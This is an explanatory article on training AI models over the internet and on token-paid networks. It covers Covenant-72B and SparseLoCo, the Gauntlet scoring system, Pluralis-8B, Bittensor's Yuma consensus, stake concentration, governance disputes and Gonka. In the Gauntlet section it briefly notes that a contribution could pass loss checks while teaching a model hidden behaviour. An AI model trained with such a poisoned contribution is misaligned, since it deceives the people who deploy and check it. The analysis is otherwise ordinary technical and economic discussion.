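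Rewarding participants is also harder for an AI network than for Bitcoin, whose software pays miners in a currency it creates. An AI network has to produce a model that customers will pay for, or persuade people to value its token before it has one. Even Bitcoin's rewards are modest by the standards of AI. At the price in late November 2026, they came to about $10 billion a year, which is roughly the most that miners can afford to spend. Anthropic alone spent nearly $9 billion on compute in six months.

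AI has one advantage over mining for newcomers, which is that better AI can create new uses and enlarge the market for several developers. Bitcoin's prize is fixed, so one miner's gain is always another's loss. But if most AI customers choose whichever model is slightly better, a developer's revenue rises faster than its investment, which leaves room for fewer competitors. Arnosti and Weinberg represent this situation with α above 1.

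The largest difference is that mining lacks recursive usefulness. Winning a block brings a miner money, but the block does not help design a better chip or find cheaper power. Suppose instead that the competitors in the earlier example are AI developers, and that each new model lowers the cost of one of the two cheaper developers by 10 per cent and helps nobody else. The table shows the resulting shares.

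| Improvements | Leader's cost | Leader's share | Competitor with cost 1.0 | Competitor with cost 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 41.9% | 35.5% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 46.2% | 33.6% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 50.2% | 31.7% | 18.1% |

After three improvements, the leader has more than half of the market, though the rules of entry have not changed. Leaks and published research would slow this concentration by lowering competitors' costs too.

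Nockchain concedes that machine intelligence may improve itself, and that if one developer gets far enough ahead, others might never be able to compete again. It argues that an open network may therefore have to get there first. Bitcoin is weak evidence that one could, because it started with no competitor in mining and never had to catch a leader whose own product helped it advance faster.

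## Covenant-72B and training over the internet

In March 2026 the start-up Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. At least 70 participants had trained it over the internet on their own or rented machines. They could join without approval and earned tokens on a network called Bittensor.

Covenant-72B is good evidence that training over the internet works for a model comparable to those of 2023, but the evidence on cost and scale is much weaker. The opinion piece *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026) goes further, citing Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B as proof that training outside data centres has overcome every major objection, including those about feasibility, cost and scalability.

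### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

In the simplest form of large-scale training, many machines hold copies of the same model and divide the text among themselves. Each step has three parts:

1. Each machine reads its share of the text and works out a gradient, a list with one suggested correction for every weight.
2. The machines exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every machine applies the averaged correction, so the copies stay identical.

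The next gradient depends on the corrected weights, so the machines have to finish the exchange before they continue. If they skipped it, their copies of the weights would drift apart, and corrections computed for one copy would fit the others less and less well.

At 32 bits per value, one gradient for Covenant-72B takes up 291 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second, the speed Covenant AI assumed for its participants, would take almost six hours. The run had about 186,000 steps, so uploading a gradient at every step would alone have taken 125 years. Links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham and colleagues, and links inside a server carry hundreds.

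Waiting for every machine also makes training fragile. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, although Meta controlled all the hardware. On an open network, participants can also leave at any time.

### How to exchange less

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets each participant take many training steps alone. In each round, participants start with the same weights, train on different text, and then share how their weights have changed. Averaging these changes gives the next shared model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

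Each report still contains a value for every weight. Participants can shorten it by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits. They keep the unsent remainder and add it to their next report, a technique called error feedback.

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines all of these. In one round, participant r calculates:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵣ + Δᵣ))

new eᵣ = β × eᵣ + Δᵣ − sᵣ

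Everyone then updates the shared model:

new θ = θ − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_R) ÷ R

θ is the shared set of weights, θᵣ is the participant's own set after its local steps, and Δᵣ is the change between them. The participant multiplies the remainder from earlier rounds, eᵣ, by β, which was 0.95, and adds it to Δᵣ. Top-k picks the largest values from the sum, and Q rounds them to produce the message, sᵣ. Whatever the message leaves out becomes the new remainder. Everyone then averages the messages from all R participants, multiplies the average by α, and subtracts the result from the shared weights. α was 1 for most of the run, and Covenant AI lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed.

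Suppose training pushes one weight by 0.3 every round, but only changes above 0.8 are large enough to send. The accumulated change is 0.3 after one round, 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585 after two, and 0.856 after three, when the participant sends it. Small changes that persist over several rounds are therefore still sent, but late.

*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by training 512-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, with eight participants. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts new text, so lower is better. DeMo, a method from the company Nous Research, compresses its messages but sends one at every training step.

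| Method | Share of values sent | Message size | Exchanges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10 MB | 2,445 | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17 MB | 163 | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo almost matched ordinary training while sending 3.12 per cent of values and nearly 900 times less data. Surprisingly for a method that discards so much, it also beat DiLoCo. DiLoCo needs momentum, a running total of past movements that keeps the model moving in a consistent direction. Without momentum, DiLoCo's loss rises to 2.87. Sarfi and colleagues found that adding top-k selection directly to DiLoCo works poorly, but that the remainder can replace the momentum because it also accumulates past movements.

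These models were small, and the best result used less demanding settings than the large run. Covenant-72B had up to 20 contributors in a round, used 30 local steps instead of 15, and sent messages containing 1.56 per cent of the values.

### Covenant-72B's traffic

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change took 14 bits, 2 for its rounded size and 12 for its position in the block (2¹² = 4,096). The compression is therefore:

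(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

This reduced each message from 291 gigabytes to about 2. Participants also sent messages only once every 30 steps, which cut traffic by a further factor of 30, for a total reduction of about 4,400 times.

Each round of Covenant-72B's run consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds for everything else, so the machines were training about 94.5 per cent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, the figure was 82 per cent, and exchanges between machines took more than eight minutes.

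The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes about two and a half minutes, and downloading 20 messages of that size takes more than ten. The figures roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight chips separately. In that case, a participant needed a download speed of up to 4 gigabits a second, which few homes have.

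### How the network scored strangers' work

Someone who earns tokens for training has an incentive to send in junk, or to copy another participant's work. Covenant AI's answer was Gauntlet, a program run by a validator, the network's term for someone who checks other participants' contributions:

1. Participants train on text assigned to them and upload their messages to online storage that everyone on the network can read.
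2. The validator runs quick checks on every message, for example whether its sender is working from the current model.
3. For a sample of participants, it applies the message to the model and measures how much the loss falls on small batches of text.
4. It compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. Honest training should help more with the assigned text, so a participant with the opposite pattern gets a negative score.
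5. It combines these results with a ranking built up over earlier rounds and chooses up to 20 messages, which everyone downloads and averages.

Participants also scale each message against the median size, so nobody can dominate the average by sending enormous changes.

Gauntlet checks contributions without repeating all the training, but it gives weaker assurance than Bitcoin's check, which takes one calculation. It estimates whether a contribution helps using a few small batches of text, so the result is noisy. A contribution could also get a good loss score by improving general prediction while teaching the model some hidden behaviour.

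The scoring also concentrates control. Lidin and colleagues describe one validator choosing the contributions for the whole network in each round. Covenant AI designed the rules, chose the data, changed the learning rate during the run and did the final training for conversation offline. Strangers could join without permission, but they did not have an equal say in what the model learned. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, accusing one of the network's co-founders of holding too much control.

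On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round and the validator used 16.9 contributions. Some of the surplus was deliberate, so that reserves could replace anyone who dropped out. If all participants had equal machines, about 31 per cent of the submitted work never reached the model. After that loss and the exchange time, about 65 per cent of the machines' time went into training that the model used.

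### How good the model is

By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens took:

6 × 7.27 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The table compares Covenant-72B with two other models trained over the internet and two trained in data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday common sense (HellaSwag) and exam questions from many subjects (MMLU). The compute figures use the same rule.

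| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience, 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2, 65B | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

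Covenant-72B is clearly better than the other internet-trained models and roughly level with the two trained in data centres, Llama 2 and K2, although it used less compute than either. That is an achievement for a method that sends so little data. But Meta had released Llama 2 almost three years earlier, in July 2023, and LLM360 had released K2 almost two years earlier, in 2024.

Newer data and training recipes probably account for part of the result. Near the end of training, Covenant AI switched from ordinary web text to a better mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This last stage used about 1 per cent of the tokens but raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before this stage, Covenant-72B scored below both K2 and Llama 2 on that test. To test the network fairly, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in a data centre, which nobody has done at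 this size.

Avraham and colleagues came closer to such a test with Pluralis-8B. They ran a comparison in a data centre for 27,000 of the run's 60,000 steps, using the same data and compressed design, and the data-centre run's loss was only slightly lower. This shows that unreliable machines did little damage, but it doesn't show how much the compression reduced quality, because both runs used it.

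The conversational version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3 per cent on the MATH collection of competition problems, while those of K2 and Llama 2 scored 19.1 and 10.7. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 97.3 on problems from the same collection a year earlier. Much of this gap is due to missing later stages of training rather than the network itself, because Covenant AI used no reasoning examples in its final training.

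### Who could take part

Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Clark (2026) describes about 20 such participants in *ImportAI 449*. Each needed this much hardware because it trained a complete copy of the model. If a parameter's weight, gradient and two optimiser running averages take four bytes each, the copy takes up 1.16 terabytes of memory, whereas a good consumer graphics card has 24 to 32 gigabytes.

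*Orion-100B*, a paper from Macrocosmos, which promotes a competing method, puts the cost of such a machine at roughly $50 an hour and calls the run permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense". Covenant-72B took about 6,190 rounds of just over 21 minutes, or 91 days. At that rate, a participant who rented a machine for the whole run would have paid about $109,000, hoping to earn tokens worth more than that.

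At the same price, an average of 24.4 machines would have cost $2.7 million. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speeds and rents, the compute for the run would cost $0.6 million to $2.7 million in a data centre. The network was therefore probably no cheaper than a data centre for participants who rented their machines, but it could be cheaper for those who already owned idle ones.

The Pluralis-8B run had a lower entry requirement. Each machine held only one stage of the model, so a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough. However, the stages had to pass intermediate results to one another constantly. Uncompressed, each batch would have sent 671 megabits across every boundary between stages, which would have taken more than three seconds at the minimum permitted connection speed. Pluralis designed the model so that these results could be compressed 100-fold. Machines holding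 the same stage kept their copies similar by averaging 5 per cent of the weights every 20 steps, while training continued.

The system processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a cluster of H100 chips. Its contributors were varied, and they joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. But Pluralis supplied all the machines for the first and last stages. These machines made up 30 per cent of the pooled computing capacity. *Fair Observer* reports that the run used thousands of graphics processors, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines.

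Splitting a model this way should get easier as models grow. If a model's layers become twice as wide, the traffic between stages doubles but the calculation within each stage quadruples, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. But a much larger model would also need more stages, and each one adds a delay. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, but it was a test of the system and covered only 62.4 billion tokens. By the rule of six, it used less than a sixth of the compute of Pluralis-8B.

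### The largest run so far

Covenant-72B used more compute than any other internet training run whose size and token count are public. It used about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and 16 times as much as Pluralis-8B. Consilience comes closest in compute. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, its developer, Nous Research, called it the largest distributed run up to then, but its MMLU score in the table is no better than guessing. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience admitted only approved participants.

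Others claim the record based on parameter count. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology developed with the telephone company China Mobile, and Macrocosmos promotes its 100-billion-parameter Orion. But the size of a training run also depends on the number of tokens used. If these models use all their parameters on every token, 0G Labs's model would need about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute, and Orion would need about 800 billion.

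Plans for larger runs have been slow to produce results. After Covenant AI left, the remaining developers on its part of Bittensor planned a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). They have since released a model with 10 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that participants competed to improve the best existing version, and each winning version became the starting point for the next attempt. This method does not require constant exchange between participants, but work from losing attempts never enters the model, so the participants do not pool their compute.

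The group's next model has 110 billion parameters and uses 7.3 billion of them on each token. greyAll published only a starting version with random weights in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. The model would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

A donation has paid for a larger open training project than any carried out over the internet. In September 2026, the non-profit research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, using compute donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives figures of 23 billion parameters used per token and 18 trillion tokens, which implies 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times Covenant-72B's total. Anyone can follow the code, experiments and training logs, but the project relies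 on one donor for its compute.

### Can networks catch up?

Laboratories with little compute of their own already train models with far more compute than the networks do. DeepSeek's R1 used about eight times as much as Covenant-72B, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about twelve times as much. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest network runs used about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

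The networks had been growing much faster, however. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest network runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI gets about five and a half years, and concludes that networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

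Growth in 2026 appears to have been much slower. Consilience used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025, so twenty-fold growth would have brought the largest run to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, still the largest run with public figures, is about twelve times smaller than that. One slow year does not disprove a five-year trend, and an unfinished run could turn out to be larger. But the early growth started from tiny experiments, and each further 20-fold increase needs far more hardware than the last.

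A run 1,000 times as large as Covenant-72B that also lasted 91 days would need about 17,000 contributors at a time, with 135,000 B200 chips among them. At $50 an hour per machine, their machines would cost about $1.8 billion. So far the number of contributors has hardly grown. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 and Covenant-72B had up to 20, so most of the eightfold growth in compute between them came from a longer run and more powerful machines. Requiring still more powerful machines would make it more expensive to take part.

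Adding contributors also reduces quality, because each one trains alone for longer relative to the size of its contribution. For DiLoCo, Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. In other words, the network needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If the pattern continues, n participants need this many times the compute of a single cluster:

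n^(ln 1.5 ÷ ln 8) ≈ n^0.195

For 10,000 participants, this comes to a factor of about six, which would take another 1.3 years to make up at the growth rates above. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a result for eight participants. SparseLoCo may do better, since Sarfi and colleagues found that it kept its advantage over DiLoCo with up to 32 participants.

### How much hardware could a network attract?

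Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate an upper limit for training over the internet. Folding@home, in which volunteers donate computing time to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Over 100 days, that would amount to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to the leading models of 2023 and 2024. Bitcoin's machines and sites are worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could do a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

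Networks growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B would reach the Folding@home limit after 1.3 years and the Bitcoin limit after 2.9. Epoch AI says that growth could last three to six years, which seems too long given its own limits. The networks would probably reach either limit before they caught up with the frontier. If the frontier grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in December 2025, it would pass the Bitcoin limit of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2027.

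Both comparisons probably make AI networks look more promising than they are. Folding@home's volunteers could run separate simulations on whatever computers they had, while each Covenant-72B participant needed eight data-centre chips. Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI, so their value shows only how much investment a reward of about $10 billion a year can attract. An AI network would need a similar income to attract similar investment in hardware.

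Epoch AI also seems to have understated how far Covenant AI's network is from the frontier. It puts the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. But with 20 contributors, each round of Covenant-72B's training processed about 236 million tokens in 20 minutes, which works out at only 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, about 3,500 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's estimate that networks could grow 30-fold to match Folding@home also fits the lower speed, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

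These networks could still be worth growing even if they don't catch up. A network that reached Folding@home's scale could train a model with about five times the compute of R1, and better methods would make that compute go further than it did for 2023 models. Epoch AI expects that such networks may produce larger open-weight models than would otherwise exist, although governments would find these training runs harder to monitor than a few large data centres.

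### Reinforcement learning is easier to share out

Training over the internet may work better in the later stages. In reinforcement learning, each machine can attempt a practice task without waiting for the others. It needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text, which is far smaller than a gradient. The copy can be two to five updates old, so machines can keep working while they download new weights.

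Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. These machines used about four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If reinforcement learning's share of training keeps growing, more of the total work will suit a network.

The network still needs a strong model to start from, and INTELLECT-2 began with one that Alibaba had trained. Prime Intellect then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a data centre. The company builds networks for training over the internet, but it evidently still found a central cluster more practical for its bigger project.

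### One company with several data centres

Methods for training over slow links also help the largest companies. A developer that cannot get 10 gigawatts in one place could train a single model across ten one-gigawatt sites. Epoch AI treats this separately from training over the public internet, and expects frontier companies to use their own sites because those are more efficient. Sarfi and colleagues also present SparseLoCo as useful for links between data centres.

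Such a company has advantages over a network of strangers. It can install matching chips, lay or lease fast fibre between its sites, and repair machines when they fail. It also owns and trusts its machines, so it does not need to score their work or pay outside contributors in tokens. Better compression could therefore help Google or Microsoft at least as much as it helps Covenant AI or Pluralis, and Google and Microsoft would still decide who may join their own training runs.

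## Bittensor and payment in tokens

Bittensor, the network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, pays strangers in digital tokens for AI work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, and the computer scientist Ala Shaabana founded it in 2019. They capped the supply of its main token, TAO, at 21 million, the same limit as Bitcoin's, and gave it a similar schedule of halvings. The Block reports that the first halving cut the number of TAO issued each day from 7,200 to 3,600.

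No quick check like Bitcoin's can rank two translations or two answers to a medical question. In *The Bittensor standard*, an essay on Bittensor's own website, Timo explains that raw computing power is easy to price, but any mistake in scoring machine intelligence attracts well-funded teams who search the published code for ways to exploit it. Bittensor therefore leaves the judging to people who have locked up tokens, and pays them more when they agree with one another.

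### From new tokens to a miner's pay

Bittensor has 128 subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as running models, training them or producing trading signals. A subnet has room for up to 64 validators and 192 miners, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. New tokens reach them in four steps:

1. The network issues tokens and divides them among the subnets.
2. Miners do a task that the subnet's owner has defined. Only the output counts, so a miner who answers questions may run a model at home or quietly pay for OpenAI's.
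3. Validators test the miners and give each one a score.
4. Every 360 blocks of Bittensor's ledger, or about 72 minutes, the Yuma rule turns the scores into payments.

For years, miners received 41 per cent of a subnet's tokens, validators and their backers another 41 per cent, and the owner 18 per cent. Since October 2026, owners have been able to choose the split, as long as miners get at least 33 per cent, according to Bittensor's *Releases*. Owners can also require identity checks or contracts, so some subnets may be less open than the network as a whole.

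A validator's influence depends on its stake, which includes tokens that other holders have delegated to it. These holders share the validator's earnings after it takes a commission. They can move their tokens to another validator at any time, much as Bitcoin miners can leave a pool.

### How the Yuma rule combines scores

If holders of stake could simply vote tokens to whomever they liked, Timo points out, the most profitable choice for each would be to reward itself. The Yuma rule prevents this by ignoring praise that too little stake supports. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation. For each miner j, the benchmark bⱼ is the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake have given or exceeded, which makes it a kind of stake-weighted median. The rule clips every higher score down to the benchmark and adds up the results:

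combined score Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, bⱼ)

Sᵢ is the stake of validator i, and Wᵢⱼ is the score it gave miner j. Miner j's share of the miners' pay is its combined score divided by the sum of the combined scores of all miners in the subnet.

The table applies the rule to one miner and three validators, A, B and C.

| Stake of A, B and C | Scores from A, B and C | Benchmark | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
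| 50, 30 and 20% | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 50, 30 and 20% | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 60, 25 and 15% | 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 60, 25 and 15% | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 60, 25 and 15% | 0, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, B and C together have half the stake and both gave the miner at least 0.6, so 0.6 becomes the benchmark and C's 0.9 counts as 0.6. Exactly half is enough because Bittensor stores the threshold as 32,767 parts in 65,535, which is just under half. For the same reason, A's score of 0.9 stands in the second row, although neither B nor C agrees. A validator with 50 per cent of the stake can therefore raise a miner's benchmark by itself, but cannot push it below a score that both of the others support.

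Because A has 60 per cent, its own score is always the benchmark. A miner that A scores at zero earns nothing, whatever scores B and C give it. A has slightly less control when it wants to favour a miner, because low scores from B and C still pull the combined score down, to 0.75 in the fourth row. If the combined scores of the subnet's other miners added up to 2.0, this miner would get 20 per cent of the miners' pay in the first row, 27 per cent in the fourth and none in the last.

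Validators also lose money by disagreeing. For each miner, they divide a share of the validators' pay in proportion to their stake multiplied by their scores, and a penalty reduces any score above the benchmark. In the first row, C would receive 32 per cent of that share without the penalty and 24 per cent with the full penalty. A would receive only 40 per cent despite having half of the stake, because it scored the miner lower than the others did. (The network also averages these shares over time, so a sudden change of opinion pays off slowly.)

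A validator thus earns most by predicting the scores the others will give, which is useful only if most of them are honest and test carefully. Bittensor claims that the rule withstands manipulation when honest validators hold most of the stake. A validator could also skip the testing and copy the others' scores. Since July 2024, the network has hidden new scores for a time to make copying harder.

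Bittensor has also designed an optional alternative, Null Consensus, in which the validator with the most stake sets miners' pay. If A had 34 per cent of the stake and B and C had 33 per cent each, A would still decide alone. CoinGape's *Grayscale Advances Plans to List Bittensor ETF on NYSE Arca* reported that Bittensor had released Null Consensus, but Bittensor's own list of releases shows it as upcoming.

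### How concentrated the stake was

A rule that relies on an honest majority is safer when a dishonest majority would require many people to conspire. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, tested this with daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they may have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor, but others can check the ledger data they used.

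In the median subnet, the top 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake and received 24 per cent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, less than 1 per cent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

The 90 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most wallets belonged to miners, who need less stake. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held a median of 66 per cent of the stake. The median concentration index for stake was 0.089, equivalent to about 11 equal holders and lower than the roughly 0.155 for Bitcoin's mining pools. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the true concentration higher on every measure.

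Lui and Sun then calculated how strongly rewards correlated with stake and performance. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Participants | Correlation of stake with reward | Correlation of performance with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

The result for validators is expected, because Bittensor pays them in proportion to their stake. The result for miners is more surprising, because the Yuma formula ignores a miner's own stake. Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. Another possible explanation is that well-paid miners keep some of their earnings as stake, so high rewards lead to high stake. Lui and Sun also measure performance with a trust score based on validators' opinions, which doesn't establish whether a miner's work was objectively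 good. The study is strong evidence that wealth and income were correlated on Bittensor, but weaker evidence that good work went unpaid.

As a remedy, Lui and Sun propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake that exceeds the 88th percentile. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2 per cent to about 20 per cent. But a large holder could get around this cap by splitting its tokens among many wallets.

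### The redesign of February 2025

Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens among subnets the day after Lui and Sun's data end. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* explains that until then the 64 largest validators had decided the split by a vote weighted by stake, so in practice a much smaller group was in charge. Timo had admitted that this system had "oligopolistic tendencies" and was vulnerable to collusion.

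The redesign gave every subnet its own token, which anyone can buy with TAO from an automated pool. Miners now earn the subnet's token and can sell it for TAO. At first, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on the price of its token, so investors replaced the 64 validators in determining each subnet's share.

In the simplest kind of pool, the amount of TAO multiplied by the number of subnet tokens stays constant during a trade. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, which makes the price 0.1 TAO. A buyer who adds 100 TAO takes out about 909 tokens:

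10,000 − (1,000 × 10,000) ÷ 1,100 ≈ 909

The price rises 21 per cent, to 0.121 TAO, and the subnet's share of new TAO rises with it. The redesign therefore gave small holders a say they had lacked, but rich holders can still move prices much further.

Measurements since the redesign are less detailed than Lui and Sun's. In July 2026 holders had staked 5.44 million TAO on Bittensor's root, which backs the network as a whole rather than a single subnet. This was 48.7 per cent of all TAO ever issued and 73 per cent of all staked TAO, according to Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026). A month earlier, The TAO Daily reported that one validator, owned by a company called Yuma, had passed 800,000 TAO, which would be about 11 per cent of all staked TAO. That makes Yuma a very large voter, but we would need a count of every validator's stake to know whether concentration has fallen since 2025.

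### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant-72B was Bittensor's best-known success, and Unchained credits it with a 90 per cent rise in the price of TAO in March 2026. On 9 April Covenant AI announced it was leaving. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of suspending token payments to the company's subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own chat channels, retiring its infrastructure without agreement, and timing large token sales to pressure the company.

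The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day, saying he had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because, he said, the subnets were not running and were destroying nearly all of their rewards. The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism in a channel but had not removed Dare as moderator. He said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant.

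The two men's accounts of the payments may describe the same sales. Selling a subnet's token lowers its price, which reduces the new TAO the subnet receives. Steeves acknowledged that his sales had this effect and said that any holder could do the same. If that is all that happened, a large holding was enough for him to reduce a critic's income without any special powers.

Steeves did not respond to Dare's broader charge that he controls the network. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that the holders of three keys, known as the Triumvirate, can change the network's software, and that token holders have no vote. Any two of them can do so, according to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*. The keyholders work for the Opentensor Foundation, which Steeves ran until February 2026. The foundation has not published their names. Steeves is also a core developer at the Rao Foundation,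 which operates the machines that write the ledger.

A few insiders can therefore rewrite Bittensor's rules, whereas people who run the computers that check Bitcoin's ledger can reject a change they dislike. These facts do not prove that Steeves directs the insiders. An anonymous website, Tao Papers, claims that 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure he controlled, and that the other keyholders approved them within minutes. If the site is right, the quick approvals are more worrying than the number of upgrades, because it would be normal for a core developer to write most of them.

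Miners who had nothing to do with the dispute also lost money. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, which cut the dollar value of their pay by 16 per cent for the same work.

Covenant AI promised to announce new projects outside Bittensor soon, according to The Block, but there was little public sign of them by early December. TAO Times' *From crisis to conviction* reports that Steeves presented his response on 15 April. Subnet owners can now lock up their own tokens for a fixed period, which gives investors advance warning if an owner may be about to leave. Bittensor calls the resulting measure conviction, and a challenger with enough of it can take over an established subnet. The threshold was 10 per cent in the May proposal described in The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, and Bittensor had set it at 18 per cent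 by August. The system protects investors against an owner's departure, but wealthy investors can also use it to remove an owner who has not left.

Progress on the three keys has been slower. Before the dispute, Bittensor had planned to give validators and subnet owners a vote in the first half of 2026. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August, still describes a system that is not in use:

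1. One of up to 20 selected people submits a change.
2. At least two of the three Triumvirate members have to approve it within seven days.
3. The 16 largest eligible stakeholders and 16 leading subnet owners then have one to two days to object. At least 51 per cent have to vote against the change to cancel it, and otherwise it takes effect.

These voters could block a change but not pass one that the Triumvirate opposed. Half of the seats would go to the largest holders of stake. Steeves is targeting full decentralisation around December 2027.

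### Gonka and the market for running models

Running a finished model is easier to share among strangers than training one, because separate machines can answer separate requests without waiting for each other. It is also easier to check, because if everyone knows which open-weight model a machine should be using, a second machine can repeat a sample of its work and compare the results.

Gonka is a network designed specifically for running models. Its creators, the brothers David and Daniil Liberman, were directors of product at Snap while Meta's Instagram copied one of Snapchat's main features and outgrew it. In *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI*, Liberman and Liberman (2026) blame this on Meta's control of the audience Snap depended on. They argue that compute is an even stronger point of control, because TikTok showed that a newcomer could still launch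 a social platform, but nobody can build AI without chips.

In their view, a network like Gonka would limit the power of Amazon, Microsoft and Google just by giving customers another choice, even if it never beat them. Economists call such an alternative an outside option. If a cloud company charges $1.00 for some amount of work and the network charges $1.20, customers stay with the cloud company, but it loses them if it raises its price much above $1.20. The network can therefore hold down prices even when it sells very little.

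This works only if the network has enough spare capacity for customers who want to switch. Just 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The network also cannot limit the price of Claude or any other model with private weights. For open-weight models, specialist hosts such as Fireworks already offer an alternative.

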